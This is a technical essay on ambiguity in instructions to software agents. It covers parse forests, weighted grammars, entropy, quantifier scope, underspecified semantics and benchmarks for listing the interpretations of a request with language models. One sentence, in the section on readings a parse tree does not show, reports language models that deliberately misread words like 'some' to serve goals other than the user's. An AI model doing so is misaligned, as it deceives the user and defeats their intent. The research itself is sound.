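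The world model can also be out of date. If someone has put a block into the box since the last inspection, the filter may remove the intended reading and keep a wrong one. The agent would then see only one tree and have no reason to ask, so it shouldn't let a doubtful fact remove a reading that would matter. It can check the box again, or keep the reading and treat it as unlikely.

### Weights and the best tree

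Several trees often remain after facts about the situation have ruled out others, and a statistical parser ranks those that remain. In a *probabilistic context-free grammar*, each rule has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights of all the rules for one kind of phrase add up to 1. Researchers usually estimate the weights from a *treebank*, a collection of sentences whose structures people have marked by hand. The weight of a tree is the product of the weights of its rules, with each rule counted every time the tree uses it.

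Goodman, in *Semiring Parsing*, gives an example small enough to work through:

```
S → X X    1.0
X → X X    0.2
X → x      0.8
```

The input "x x x" has two trees, since the first two letters may form a group or the last two may. To find their total weight, the parser computes an *inside weight* for every node of the forest, starting with the shortest phrases:

inside(v) = sum, over the alternatives e of v, of w(e) × the product of the inside weights of e's parts

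Here w(e) is the weight of the rule that the alternative uses. A single "x" has an inside weight of 0.8. A pair forms an X with an inside weight of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. The whole input has two alternatives, each with a weight of 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.128 = 0.1024, so its inside weight is 0.2048. The top node's inside weight is usually written Z. Li and Eisner (2009), in *First- and Second-Order Expectation Semirings*, note that the computation takes time proportional to the size of the forest. For the block command with 20 prepositional phrases, the parser handles 1,750 combinations instead of 6.5 billion trees.

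Goodman shows that the same procedure computes other quantities if its operations change. If the parser takes the maximum over the alternatives instead of their sum, it finds the weight of the best tree. If it sets every rule weight to 1 and keeps the sum, it counts the trees. A parser that returns only the best tree has therefore done almost all the work needed to find the weight of the others.

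These weights, however, cannot choose between the log instruction's two trees, which use the same rules the same number of times and so have equal products. Teaching notes from San Diego State University explain that, in general, the grammar has to treat the two trees of an ambiguity with "and" as equally probable, even when one is much more natural. The block command has the same problem. Its five trees all use the rule NP → NP PP twice and match in all their other rules, so each gets a probability of one fifth, whatever weights the treebank suggests.

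One remedy is to let the weights depend on the words. McCallum (2004), in *Probabilistic Parsing in Practice*, lists such "lexicalized" grammars among the improvements on plain probabilistic grammars. Hwa (2004), in *Sample Selection for Statistical Parsing*, uses a simple model that bases its word-based weights on counts from training data. The model decides whether a prepositional phrase describes the verb or the noun before it. For "wrote a book in three days", it takes the words "wrote", "book", "in" and "days" and checks how often this combination went with the noun in the training data. If the four words never appear together there, it tries three of them, then two, then the preposition alone. If there is no data even for the preposition, it chooses the noun.

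### What the best tree hides

Suppose that a word-based parser gives the first structure of the log instruction a weight of 0.006 and the second a weight of 0.004. Both numbers are tiny because they measure how likely the grammar is to produce this sentence, with this structure, out of all possible sentences. To compare the two structures, the parser divides each weight by their sum:

Z = 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.010

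P(age limit covers both nouns) = 0.006 / 0.010 = 0.6

P(age limit covers only the backups) = 0.004 / 0.010 = 0.4

Suppose a parser finds two trees for an instruction, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If it returns only the more probable tree, the agent receives the same output as it would if the second tree's probability were 0.000001. The agent therefore can't distinguish a near tie from a clear case, and in this near tie it will be wrong four times in ten if the probabilities are accurate.

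The problem grows with the number of ambiguities. If an instruction contains ten independent ambiguities, each with a 60–40 split, it has 1,024 trees. The most likely tree has a probability of 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.006, so it is almost certainly wrong about at least one ambiguity.

*Entropy* measures how much uncertainty remains in the whole set of trees. It is zero if one tree has all the probability and one bit if two trees are equally likely, so it corresponds roughly to the number of yes-or-no answers needed to settle the matter. Li and Eisner write it in a form that uses the tree weights directly:

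H = log Z − (1/Z) × the sum over all trees t of w(t) log w(t)

In base 2, log Z is −6.644 and the sum is −0.07615. Dividing the sum by 0.010 gives −7.615, so H = −6.644 + 7.615 = 0.97 bits. The log instruction is nearly as uncertain as a fair coin toss. The block command has five equally probable trees, so its entropy is log 5, or 2.32 bits.

The formula seems to require a list of all the trees, but the forest is enough. Li and Eisner store two numbers at each node: the inside weight p, and the sum r of w log w over all the structures of that phrase. When the parser combines two phrases, it computes

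p = p₁p₂ and r = p₁r₂ + p₂r₁

A rule with weight w likewise has p = w and r = w log w. At a packed node, the parser adds the p values of the alternatives and, separately, their r values. At the top of the forest, p is Z and r is the sum in the formula. A second pass, from the top down, computes the total weight of the trees that contain each alternative. From these totals, the agent can tell which packed node the uncertainty comes from.

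Dividing a sentence's entropy by the logarithm of its number of parses can rank uncertainty differently from the probability of the best tree. Hwa compares a sentence with four equally likely parses to one that has a single parse at 0.2 and many at 0.01. (Her probabilities for the second sentence add up to more than 1, so the figures here assume 80 parses at 0.01.) The best parse has a probability of 0.25 in the first sentence and 0.2 in the second, so a parser is slightly more likely to be wrong about the second. The second sentence also has higher entropy, at 5.8 bits against 2. After the division, however, the first sentence is the more uncertain one.

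She made the correction because she wanted to choose sentences for people to annotate, and plain entropy would have favoured long ones. An agent has less reason to make it, because a wrong guess does the same damage however long the instruction is. None of these measures includes that damage, which a system also has to weigh when deciding whether to ask a question.

Entropy over trees can also overstate the uncertainty about which action to take. The log instruction's entropy would be 0.97 bits even if both of its structures meant deleting the same files. Li and Eisner faced a similar problem in machine translation, where several trees can produce the same sentence. They can compute the entropy over trees quickly, but they note that computing it over distinct sentences is intractable.

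The probabilities can be unreliable. Hwa warns that a model may assign a probability of 1 based on a single earlier example, which leaves no room for uncertainty despite almost no evidence. Other probabilities remain uncertain even with plenty of evidence. About half of the phrases that begin with "in" should attach to the object noun, so a model that uses only the preposition will give that attachment a probability of about one half, however many examples it is trained on. Using more of the surrounding words helps in some of these cases. In others, such as the block command, every destination is sensible and the words don't favour any of them.

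Jurafsky and Martin (2026) remark in their textbook chapter *Statistical Constituency Parsing* that "with enough knowledge we can estimate the probability of just about anything". A treebank shows how people usually write, but it contains nothing about this user's server or what went wrong on it last night. Harper similarly objects to parsers that follow only the highest-ranked choice, because they find the most likely parse without regard to context, and that parse may not be the correct one.

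### Why a short list of parses is not enough

As a compromise, parser developers for years kept the 30 or 50 best trees so that a slower program could choose again among them with better information. Huang (2008) points out in *Forest Reranking* that fifty trees typically represent only five or six binary choices, since five choices produce 32 combinations and six produce 64. He also cites a finding by Michael Collins from 2000 that 41% of the correct parses were missing from lists of about 30. Longer sentences make this worse, because the number of trees grows exponentially while the list stays the same length.

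A list of the most probable trees can leave out the alternative that matters. Suppose an instruction has six harmless ambiguities, each split evenly, and one dangerous ambiguity split 60–40. There are 128 trees. The 64 trees with the likelier reading of the dangerous ambiguity each have a probability of about 0.0094, and the other 64 each have about 0.0063. A list of the 50 most probable trees therefore contains only trees with the likelier reading. An agent that inspected the list would find that reading in 50 different structures and could easily conclude that it was certain. The forest keeps both readings as alternatives in a packed node, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

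Huang compared lists and forests on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. For each sentence, he found the candidate closest to the structure marked by human annotators and scored how well the two agreed. This score is the highest that a perfect selection method could achieve with the available candidates. It was 96.7 out of 100 for lists of 50 trees, and doubling the lists to 100 added only half a point. The forests reached 97.8 and took up an eighth of the space of the 50-tree lists. These forests were also incomplete, because the full ones were so large that Huang first removed every alternative whose best tree fell too far below the best tree overall.

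Newer parsers passed those systems in accuracy long ago, but the arithmetic of the lists doesn't depend on accuracy. It applies to any system that keeps a few complete candidates, including one that samples readings from a language model. Adding candidates helps only if they differ on the choices that matter.

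## Readings that a parse tree does not show

A forest can hold every tree of an instruction and still miss the choice that matters, because several readings may share one tree. Each of these commands has one grammatical structure and at least two readings:

- "Send every manager a report." All the managers may get the same report, or each may get a different one.
- "If the script overwrites the file, delete it." The agent may delete the file or the script.
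- "Delete the unused keys." A key may be a secret for encrypting data or a database column for looking up records.
- "Delete some of the screenshots." In logic, "some" means "at least one", so an agent that deletes them all has complied. Most people who say this expect a few to remain, because otherwise they would have said "all".

A grammar classifies "it" as a noun phrase and "keys" as a noun, and its rules can be applied without knowing anything more about either word. Saparina and Lapata cite work in which language models deliberately misread words like "some" to serve goals other than the user's.

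Bunt (2008), in *Semantic Underspecification*, groups pronouns with word senses, since in both cases a single word has several possible values. He puts the manager command in a separate class, because its words are clear and the uncertainty lies in how their meanings combine. Together these ambiguities produce far more readings than there are trees. Bunt repeats an estimate that word senses and quantifier order alone give an average written Dutch sentence, about 12 words long, some two million readings.

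### Two logical forms from one tree

Words such as "every", "a" and "most" are *quantifiers*, which indicate how many members of a group a statement covers. In a logical form, a quantifier has a variable, a *restriction* that limits what the variable can stand for, and a *body* that makes a claim about it. The manager command has two logical forms:

```
every(m, manager(m), some(r, report(r), send(r, m)))
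some(r, report(r), every(m, manager(m), send(r, m)))
```

In the first, for every manager m there is a report r that the agent sends to m. The choice of report comes after the choice of manager, so the report can differ from one manager to the next. In the second, there is one report r that the agent sends to every manager. The outer quantifier has *wide scope*, or *outscopes* the inner one.

The second formula implies the first, because if every manager gets the same report, each manager gets a report. An agent could therefore satisfy both by sending one report to everybody, but this is not a safe default because the formulas don't specify which report each manager should get. If the user wanted each manager to see only their own team's salaries, sending everybody a report with all the salaries would be a worse mistake than sending separate reports when the user wanted one.

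### Five readings out of six orders

Three quantifiers can stand in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and n quantifiers in n! orders. In 1987, Hobbs and Shieber, in *An Algorithm for Generating Quantifier Scopings*, showed that some of these orders produce no reading at all. Their example is "Every representative of a company saw most samples":

| Order, widest scope first | Reading |
|---|---|
| company, representative, samples | There is one company whose representatives each saw most samples, perhaps different ones. |
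| company, samples, representative | There is one company, and for most samples, all its representatives saw that sample. |
| samples, company, representative | For most samples, there is a company, perhaps a different one each time, whose representatives all saw that sample. |
| representative, company, samples | Everyone who represents any company saw most samples, perhaps different ones. |
| samples, representative, company | For most samples, everyone who represents any company saw that sample. |
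| representative, samples, company | None |

In the last order, the company would have to vary with the sample as well as with the representative. But the company helps to determine who counts as a representative, so it belongs in the restriction of "every":

```
every(r, representative(r) & some(c, company(c), of(r, c)), ... saw(r, s) ...)
```

"Most samples" must have the s in the body within its scope. To outscope "a company" as well, it would have to stand outside the whole formula. It would then also outscope "every", but the order requires "every" to outscope "most samples".

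Hobbs and Shieber's algorithm never produces this order. It starts from a formula in which the quantified phrases are still where the sentence has them:

```
saw(<every r: representative(r) & of(r, <some c: company(c)>)>,
    <most s: sample(s)>)
```

At each step, the algorithm removes one phrase, replaces it with its variable, and wraps the quantifier around the whole formula, so the phrase it removes last has the widest scope. It cannot remove "a company" while it is inside the phrase about representatives. When it removes the larger phrase, it can either give "a company" scope inside that phrase's restriction or leave it for a later step.

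If it takes out "most samples" first and the representatives second, the company either stays in the restriction or comes out last, which gives two readings. If it takes out the representatives first, the company can stay in the restriction, come out before the samples, or come out after them, which brings the total to five.

The gap between the number of quantifier orders and the number of readings grows as a sentence gains quantifiers. "Some representative of every department in most companies saw a few samples" has 24 possible orders but only 14 readings. If the sentence ends with "a few samples of each product", it has 120 orders and 42 readings. A program that treated every order as a reading would list 78 *spurious readings*, which the longer sentence does not allow.

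The numbers 5, 14 and 42 are Catalan numbers, and they were also the numbers of trees for the block command. In these sentences, each quantified phrase connects to the next in a chain. The outermost quantifier divides the chain into two parts that can vary independently, just as the choice of a destination divided the block command. By contrast, the three quantified phrases in "Most clerks sent every manager a report" all belong directly to the verb, and all six orders of the quantifiers are valid.

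Hobbs and Shieber's algorithm removes only the readings that are structurally impossible. In "I've met a child of every man in this room", one quantifier order would require a single child with all the men as parents, and the algorithm leaves that reading to be excluded by world knowledge. Hobbs and Shieber also describe rules of thumb for picking a likely order, such as that "each" usually outscopes "some", or that the quantifier that comes first in the sentence has wider scope. For the manager command, the second rule selects the reading with possibly different reports, and applying it would mean choosing a reading without saying so, just as attaching a modifier to the nearest noun would.

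### A forest for scope

Since the number of scopings can grow even faster than the number of trees, researchers looked for a way to store them together. An *underspecified representation* is a single object that stands for all the scopings of a sentence and leaves their order open. One widely used kind is minimal recursion semantics, which Copestake, Flickinger and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal Recursion Semantics*, built for large grammars of English. It cuts the logical form into labelled pieces. For the manager command, they are:

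```
h1: every(m, h2, h3)     h2: manager(m)
h4: some(r, h5, h6)      h5: report(r)
h7: send(r, m)
```

The labels h3 and h6 mark holes because no piece has either label yet. Putting h4 into h3 and h7 into h6 gives the reading in which the reports may differ. Putting h1 into h6 and h7 into h3 gives the reading with one report. No other way of filling the holes produces a complete formula.

Longer sentences need explicit constraints on what may fill a hole. Without them, Copestake and colleagues' example "Every nephew of some famous politician runs" could also mean that everyone who runs is the nephew of a famous politician. Their constraint requires the restriction of "every" to contain the piece about nephews, with only other quantifiers above that piece within the restriction.

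A *dominance graph* represents the same information as a diagram. Its nodes form the pieces of the formula, and extra lines show which piece must end up somewhere above which. Koller, Regneri and Thater (2008), in *Regular tree grammars as a formalism for scope underspecification*, turned such graphs into grammars. A *regular tree grammar* resembles a context-free grammar, but its rules build trees instead of strings of words. A logical form is itself a tree, with the outermost quantifier at the top. This grammar generates the two forms of the manager command:

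```
S → every(M, A) | some(R, B)
A → some(R, C)
B → every(M, C)
M → manager(m)
R → report(r)
C → send(r, m)
```

S works like a packed node with two alternatives, and both readings share M, R and C. Koller and colleagues also compare the grammar to a parse chart, because it stores a set of readings compactly in the same way that a chart stores a set of parse trees. They tested the grammar approach on 999 sentences from tourism texts. The most ambiguous sentence had about 4.5 trillion scopings, which fitted into about 75,000 rules, and an ordinary PC computed them in 15 seconds.

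Scopings can also be filtered in the same way as parses. One of the test sentences describes campers who put up their tents "in the lee of a small hillside" and cook in the open. It has 480 scopings but only two meanings, because exchanging two neighbouring quantifiers often doesn't change the meaning. Koller and colleagues wrote a second grammar that accepts only one order of each interchangeable pair, and kept the trees that both grammars generate. On the 950 sentences with fewer than 650,000 scopings, the median number of scopings fell from dozens to eight. For 96% of the sentences, exactly one scoping per meaning remained. The program took 25 seconds, while comparing the scopings in pairs took about seven hours.

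The guarantee on size is weaker than the cubic bound for parse forests, because a scope grammar can grow exponentially with the number of pieces. A list of readings can grow factorially, which is much faster. For ten pieces, 2 to the tenth power is about a thousand, while 10! is more than 3.6 million. Koller and colleagues cite a proof by Ebert that any notation able to describe every possible subset of the readings must sometimes use exponential space. A system that removes readings one at a time, in no pattern, may lose the grammar's advantage in size.

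A program can leave the holes open until a decision depends on them. Copestake and colleagues note that machine translation rarely needs to settle scope, because the translation is usually the same whichever reading is meant. Likewise, an agent doesn't need to settle the scope of the manager command if the company has only one manager.

The same kind of object can also represent word senses and pronouns. Bunt describes question-answering systems whose formulas contained ambiguous terms, which a later step replaced with precise ones. The word "keys" would become one term with two possible values. These alternatives come from a dictionary instead of a grammar, so the readings omit any sense the dictionary lacks.

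The candidate referents of a pronoun or similar phrase come from the conversation and from whatever the speakers can see. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studies dialogues in which one person tells another what to build from blocks in Minecraft. In one dialogue, the builder guesses what "the previous one" refers to, acts, and is told "not the one you just placed". To list the candidates, a program would have needed a record of the blocks and the order in which the builder placed them.

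### Where the alternatives have no grammar

Ambiguities of scope, word sense and reference leave a system with a finite list of readings to choose from, but a missing detail may not. Saparina and Lapata point out that users regularly omit details, either to be brief or by accident. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, give the example "Set an alarm to wake me up". A program can detect that the time is missing, because the description of the alarm function includes one, but nothing in the sentence narrows down the 1,440 minutes in a day. For some missing details, a list of options exists outside the sentence, such as the inventory of servers or, for a missing year, the dates in a database.

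Other gaps have no list or slot that reveals them. Bunt's example is an instruction to paint a window frame green in a house that is getting two shades of green. "Green" would be precise enough elsewhere, but here the painter needs to know which shade. Pairs of nouns cause a similar problem. "Delete the customer files" may refer to files about customers, files from customers or files that customers can open. Bunt sees no limit to the relations that such a pair can express, and the parse tree is the same for all of them.

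The best-known measurement of such ambiguities comes from questions that people typed into Google. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 of these questions. When a question had several answers, the workers rewrote it once for each answer, so that each version had only one. For example, one user asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its release in cinemas on 16 November.

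More than one answer turned up for 51% of the questions in the development set and 56% in the test set. Min and colleagues classified the ambiguities in a random sample of 100 questions, some of which belonged to several types:

| Type of ambiguity | Share | Example of what is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 39% | Whether a couple's "marriage" in a TV series means the informal or the legal one |
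| Property | 27% | Whether the number of episodes includes a special |
| Person or thing | 23% | Which of two football players named Clay Matthews |
| Type of answer | 16% | Whether "who sings" asks for the group or its lead singer |
| Time | 13% | Which season "the new season" is |
| Several questions in one | 3% | Who was "british pm and viceroy" during a certain period |

Only the last type resembles a choice between grammatical structures, since "pm and viceroy" could describe two people or one person with two offices. The others depend on facts about the world. For example, a question about Clay Matthews looks clear to someone who has heard of only one person with that name.

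Unlike a parser, Min and colleagues' workers could not tell when their list was complete. In the training set, where only one worker looked for answers to each question, 47% of the questions were ambiguous. Min and colleagues attribute the lower figure to answers that the worker missed. Even in the development set, two workers who searched independently often found different answers, and their agreement averaged 60.8 out of 100.

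### How much a syntactic forest could catch

The Google questions suggest that a forest would miss most of the ambiguity in short requests for facts, but the amount of ambiguity depends on how it is defined. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) re-examined part of the same data under a stricter rule, which counts a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under one interpretation. Asking where the oldest bristlecone pine stands is not ambiguous under this rule, because one person can name the mountain and another the state, and both are right. Of the 1,679 questions they kept, Lee and colleagues changed 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous, about a third of those originally labeled ambiguous, and only 15 in the other direction. Their rule also treats a group and its lead singer as compatible answers, so much of the "type of answer" row would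 disappear.

When requests to software agents are unclear, the cause is also often something a parse tree does not show. Wang and colleagues asked ten volunteers to write 1,000 requests for 100 online services and sorted the problematic ones into four categories. Of these, 56.0% lacked essential information and 11.3% had several possible referents, such as a title shared by several films. The rest contained errors or asked for something the service could not do. No category covered grammatical structure, so a request with two bracketings would have been put in another category or missed. The volunteers also wrote each request for one particular service, which leaves little room for the long lists and modifiers that produce multiple trees.

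Ambiguous reference may be a smaller problem than people assume. Annotators marked 7,600 expressions in 100 of the Minecraft dialogues and found 149 (about 2%) ambiguous. Many of those were harmless, like the "that" in "that's perfect".

One source, *Lexara* (2026), counts syntactic ambiguity separately. In 16 conversations with a data-analysis assistant, it finds 18 utterances with several possible grammatical structures, 32 that refer back to something without naming it, and 64 cases of implied or unstated details. These figures don't fit the paper's total of 27 ambiguous utterances, so they show that syntactic ambiguity occurs in such conversations, but not how often.

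No good count exists of the ambiguities in instructions that people give to agents. *ECLAIR* (2025), which describes a system for asking clarifying questions in an Adobe assistant, objects that many ambiguity datasets are synthetic and lack the range of real conversations. Running a parser over real instructions wouldn't give a good count either, because it would include trees that no reader would consider and differences that don't affect the meaning. Harper gives the example "I sailed the ship in the ocean", which is true under both of its structures or under neither.

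A useful count would need instructions that people gave at work, several annotators for each one, and a record of which readings come from the grammar and which lead to different actions. On the present evidence, a syntactic forest would catch a small part of the ambiguity in short questions and single-service requests. It would probably catch more in longer instructions like the one about logs and backups, where conditions, lists and exceptions can be combined in more ways.

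## Listing readings with a language model instead of a grammar

A language model can propose many of the readings that a parse tree leaves out. Given "Delete the unused keys" and a description of the system, it can suggest both senses of "keys" without a handwritten rule for the word. It can write each reading as an English paraphrase or as executable code, such as a database query.

A parse forest is guaranteed to contain every structure the grammar can build for an instruction, but a language model's list may omit readings that the instruction allows. A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A valid reading whose wording needs an unlikely token may never appear. The list can also repeat a reading in different words. For example, "Remove every log, plus the old backups" and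 "Delete all logs and any backups older than 30 days" may appear as separate outputs even though they express the same reading.

### Five outputs, one reading

The simplest way to list readings is to take the model's most probable outputs, much as parser developers once kept the 50 best trees. Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023), in *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, tried this on their AmP dataset. It covers five types of ambiguity: where a phrase like "with the telescope" attaches, how "every" and "a" interact in either order (two types), what a pronoun refers to, and how "and" groups with "or". Each type had 200 test sentences, each with two logical forms.

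The prompt gave the models the parts needed to build both logical forms. For the telescope sentences, it showed how to translate "the boy saw the man", "the boy saw with the telescope" and "the boy with the telescope", but it included no sentence that combined them. The score was the percentage of sentences for which both logical forms were among the model's five most probable outputs.

Seven models were each scored on five types of ambiguity, and 28 of the 35 scores were zero. The highest was 15%, for a code model with 16 billion parameters on sentences like "the man drank and ate or swam". Some models failed because they could not write the logic at all, but GPT-3.5 produced one of the two readings of the telescope sentences almost every time and never produced both. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a model's top five outputs tended to be variations of the same logical form.

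People were much less certain about these sentences. Three annotators each judged 80 of them and disagreed on 38. The 16-billion-parameter model gave most of the attachment and scope sentences extreme probabilities, whatever words they contained.

In a second experiment, the models did far better when each prompt included ten translated sentences of the same type as the test sentence, some with one reading and some with the other. For sentences with "every" and "a", a model with 2 billion parameters produced each reading about as often as that reading appeared in the prompt. But to write such a prompt, a developer must already know that this type of sentence is ambiguous and have examples of each reading. This is nearly as much work as writing a grammar rule, and the prompt, like the rule, covers only the ambiguities somebody thought of.

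### Ambiguous questions about databases

Much of the later work uses database questions, because a program can check whether two readings differ by running a query for each. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) counts a question as ambiguous if at least two SQL queries can answer it and return different results. The benchmark has 1,277 ambiguous questions on 846 databases, with each reading written as both an unambiguous question and a SQL query.

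The questions fall into three types. In the first, a question such as "What activities does each gym offer?" may mean the activities that all gyms have in common or a separate list for each gym. Questions of the second type can be bracketed in the same two ways as the log instruction. In the third, a word fits more than one part of the database, so the answer to "Who issued CD Special?" may be the bank or the branch. Saparina and Lapata call this third type vagueness, although its readings are definite.

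Ordinary databases rarely support such questions. If no two gyms in the data offered the same class, the first reading of the gym question would return nothing. Saparina and Lapata therefore had a language model generate databases in which both readings have an answer, and then had people write the questions.

Language models from 2024 usually gave only one reading of an ambiguous question. When prompted for all valid queries, Llama 3 70B, which covered the most readings, returned the full set for 1.9% of the ambiguous questions, and GPT-4o did so for 0.4%. Llama did no better with *beam search*, which extends several of the most likely partial outputs in parallel. With five outputs, it returned every valid query for 1.4% of the questions.

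The models' choice of reading was also very consistent. When Llama found at least one correct query for a bracketing question, that query applied the modifier to both nouns 98% of the time. This reading would happen to be the safe one for the log instruction, but following it for "Keep the logs and backups from this week and delete everything else" would delete last week's logs.

### Writing the interpretations first

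Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, made use of this regularity. If a model always produces the same kind of reading, another model can learn what it leaves out. Their method works in two stages, interpretation and then translation into SQL:

1. A general language model lists the interpretations it finds, in English.
2. A second model reads the question and this list and adds the missing interpretations. If there are none, it writes "All interpretations are covered."
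3. A third model translates each interpretation into SQL.

The first two steps make up the interpretation stage. To train the second model, Saparina and Lapata ran the queries for the first model's interpretations and compared the results with those of the reference queries. If a reference query had no match, the first model had missed that interpretation, and they trained the second model to produce it.

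The second model was trained on AmbiQT, an earlier benchmark whose databases contain near-synonyms, such as a "singer" column beside a "performer" column. On that benchmark, the extra step raised full coverage, the percentage of ambiguous questions with every valid reading in the output, from 26.0% to 53.2%. On AMBROSIA, which has other kinds of ambiguity, full coverage rose only from 16.9% to 18.8%, so training on synonyms did not help much with ambiguous bracketing and quantifiers.

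Asking the first model to review its own list reduced full coverage on AMBROSIA from 16.9% to 5.9%, because the model removed valid readings. Self-review is therefore a poor substitute for the filters that a parser uses.

The SQL model can miss a query even when it has the right reading. When Saparina and Lapata gave it the interpretations that people had written for AMBROSIA, it produced all the right queries for only 49.0% of the questions. When trained on AMBROSIA, their two-stage method produced all the right queries for 30.5% of the questions in a smaller test set. A model that they trained to write all the queries directly scored 66.4% on that set but only 10.2% on AmbiQT, where the two-stage method scored 30.0%.

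### IntentRL

In *Reasoning about Intent*, first posted in November 2025, Saparina and Lapata replaced the stages with a single response. Their method, IntentRL, trains a small model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, to analyse the request in writing and then list up to five interpretations, each followed by its answer. For a clear request, the model should list only one.

Training uses reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes 16 responses, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The program needs the valid answers but no written interpretations or clarifying questions. It counts a query as correct if the query returns the same result as a reference query. It pairs each reference with at most one output, so repeating an answer doesn't raise the score.

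The score depends on whether the question is ambiguous:

recall = matched reference answers / all reference answers (for ambiguous questions)

precision = matched outputs / all outputs (for clear questions)

Suppose the model lists three queries for "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget": one that applies the budget to both genres, one that applies it only to thrillers, and one for films that belong to both genres. The list includes both valid readings, so recall is 2/2 and the response gets full marks despite the spurious third query. If the user had written "with a 20M budget each", only one of the three queries would be right, and the score would be the precision, 1/3. The scoring therefore penalizes spurious readings only on clear questions.

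That makes the mix of training questions important. AMBROSIA's training set has more than twice as many clear questions as ambiguous ones, so Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without this repetition, the model learned to give a single answer. Its precision on ambiguous questions rose from 77.5% to 85.0%, but its full coverage fell from 74.1% to 9.2%.

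The table gives the results on AMBROSIA's 131 ambiguous test questions. Recall here is the average share of valid readings that the outputs cover, and precision is the share of outputs that match a valid reading.

| System | Recall | Precision | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 22.5% | 30.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 49.5% | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, prompted | 50.3% | 45.7% | 16.0% |
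| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 46.2% | 48.9% | 18.3% |
| Two-stage method | 59.7% | 26.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to copy reference responses | 68.5% | 75.6% | 58.8% |
| IntentRL (Qwen3 4B) | 82.4% | 77.5% | 74.1% |

IntentRL, a small trained model, beat a prompted 235B model, almost 60 times its size, by 56 points of full coverage on AMBROSIA. Part of that lead comes from familiarity with the benchmark. IntentRL had trained on thousands of AMBROSIA questions and could learn, for instance, which columns the references include, while a prompted model that adds a helpful column gets no credit for an otherwise correct query. On AmbiQT, which neither model had trained on, IntentRL reached 49.1% full coverage and the 235B model 38.2%. That 11-point lead is probably a fairer measure of what the training adds on unfamiliar databases. The model trained to copy reference responses reached only 9.1%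 on AmbiQT, so it had mostly learned AMBROSIA's patterns.

Saparina and Lapata also trained a version for conversation, where questions refer to a passage and to earlier turns. It found every valid answer to 61.0% of the ambiguous questions. On clear questions, it included the right answer 90.9% of the time, but its precision was 40.7%, so roughly six in ten of its outputs did not match the reference answer. The untrained model's precision was 40.6%, so training made the right answer more likely to appear but did not meaningfully reduce the proportion of extra answers.

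A list can contain the right queries and still mislead the user if the English descriptions don't match them. For the film request, the model's five interpretations included queries for both bracketings, so a score based on results would count both as found. But none of the five descriptions included the reading in which the budget applies only to thrillers. One described films "that are either horror or thriller" and have the budget, but its query had no parentheses. SQL groups "and" before "or", so the query returned horror films of any budget. Human judges found about 92% of the interpretations in a sample from AMBROSIA compatible with the answers paired with them. In the remaining cases, a user who picks by the description gets the wrong query.

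### Clarifying questions need the list too

Saparina and Lapata tested whether an open question, such as "What did you mean by the budget?", could make the list unnecessary. In their pipeline, a model asked an open-ended question, a larger model simulated every reply a user might give, and the first model answered once for each reply.

| Readings the model had before it asked | Full coverage on AMBROSIA |
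|---|---|
| None | 8.4% |
| Its own, untrained | 6.1% |
| IntentRL's | 59.5% |
| IntentRL's, with IntentRL also asking and answering | 63.4% |

None of these matched the 74.1% that IntentRL reached by showing its list directly. Some questions were about the wrong part of the request, and some simulated users left out a possible reply. The test somewhat favours the list, because no model had been trained to ask questions and real users may answer better than simulated ones. The differences within the table are more informative. The same untrained model asked questions that distinguished between the readings when it was given good ones, but it did worse with poor readings than with none.

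### Why samples repeat themselves

Another way to look for several readings is to ask the model the same question many times and collect the different answers, which researchers call *parallel sampling*. This would work if the model's answers varied as much as users' intentions. Suppose 40% of users who write a certain sentence mean the second reading, and the model produces that reading in 40% of its samples. The chance that ten samples all miss it is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

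If the model instead writes the second reading in 2% of its samples, the chance that n samples all miss it is

0.98ⁿ

which is 82% for ten samples. To bring it below 5%, the system would need 149 samples.

Saparina and Lapata measured this with the untrained Qwen3 4B. Its full coverage on AMBROSIA was 0.0% with one, five or ten samples per question. Larger models repeat themselves as well. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two GPT-6 models on requests that leave one step of a calculation open. For "average rental price per day", a system may average each film's daily price or divide the average price by the average number of days. Five samples from any one model contained both versions for at most 14 of 55 such requests. When the prompt asked Sonnet to state its assumptions and give alternatives, a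 single response contained both versions for 34 of them.

The models can usually compute the readings they leave out. When Xu and colleagues explicitly asked a model for a reading it had omitted, it computed that reading correctly in 72% to 94% of cases.

The problem starts at the token where the readings diverge. For the request "Show German books", a query must join the books table to either the authors table or the publishers table. *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity* (Jiang, Mitsopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of the two table names gets nearly all the probability at that token. Beam search then fills the beam with queries that differ only in ways that don't matter, such as a trailing semicolon or a different join order.

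Some of this one-sidedness seems to come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 50 sampled translations of ambiguous Chinese sentences from each model. Models trained only on general internet text kept more of the uncertainty between readings, while those trained to follow instructions leaned towards the most common one. An assistant's consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that the question was clear.

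A model that writes its readings in one list can include a less likely reading even when another is much more probable. It has been prompted for different readings, and it writes the second entry with the first already in its context. The second reading can therefore be likely at that point even if the model would rarely write it first. Independent samples don't have this benefit because each is generated without access to the others.

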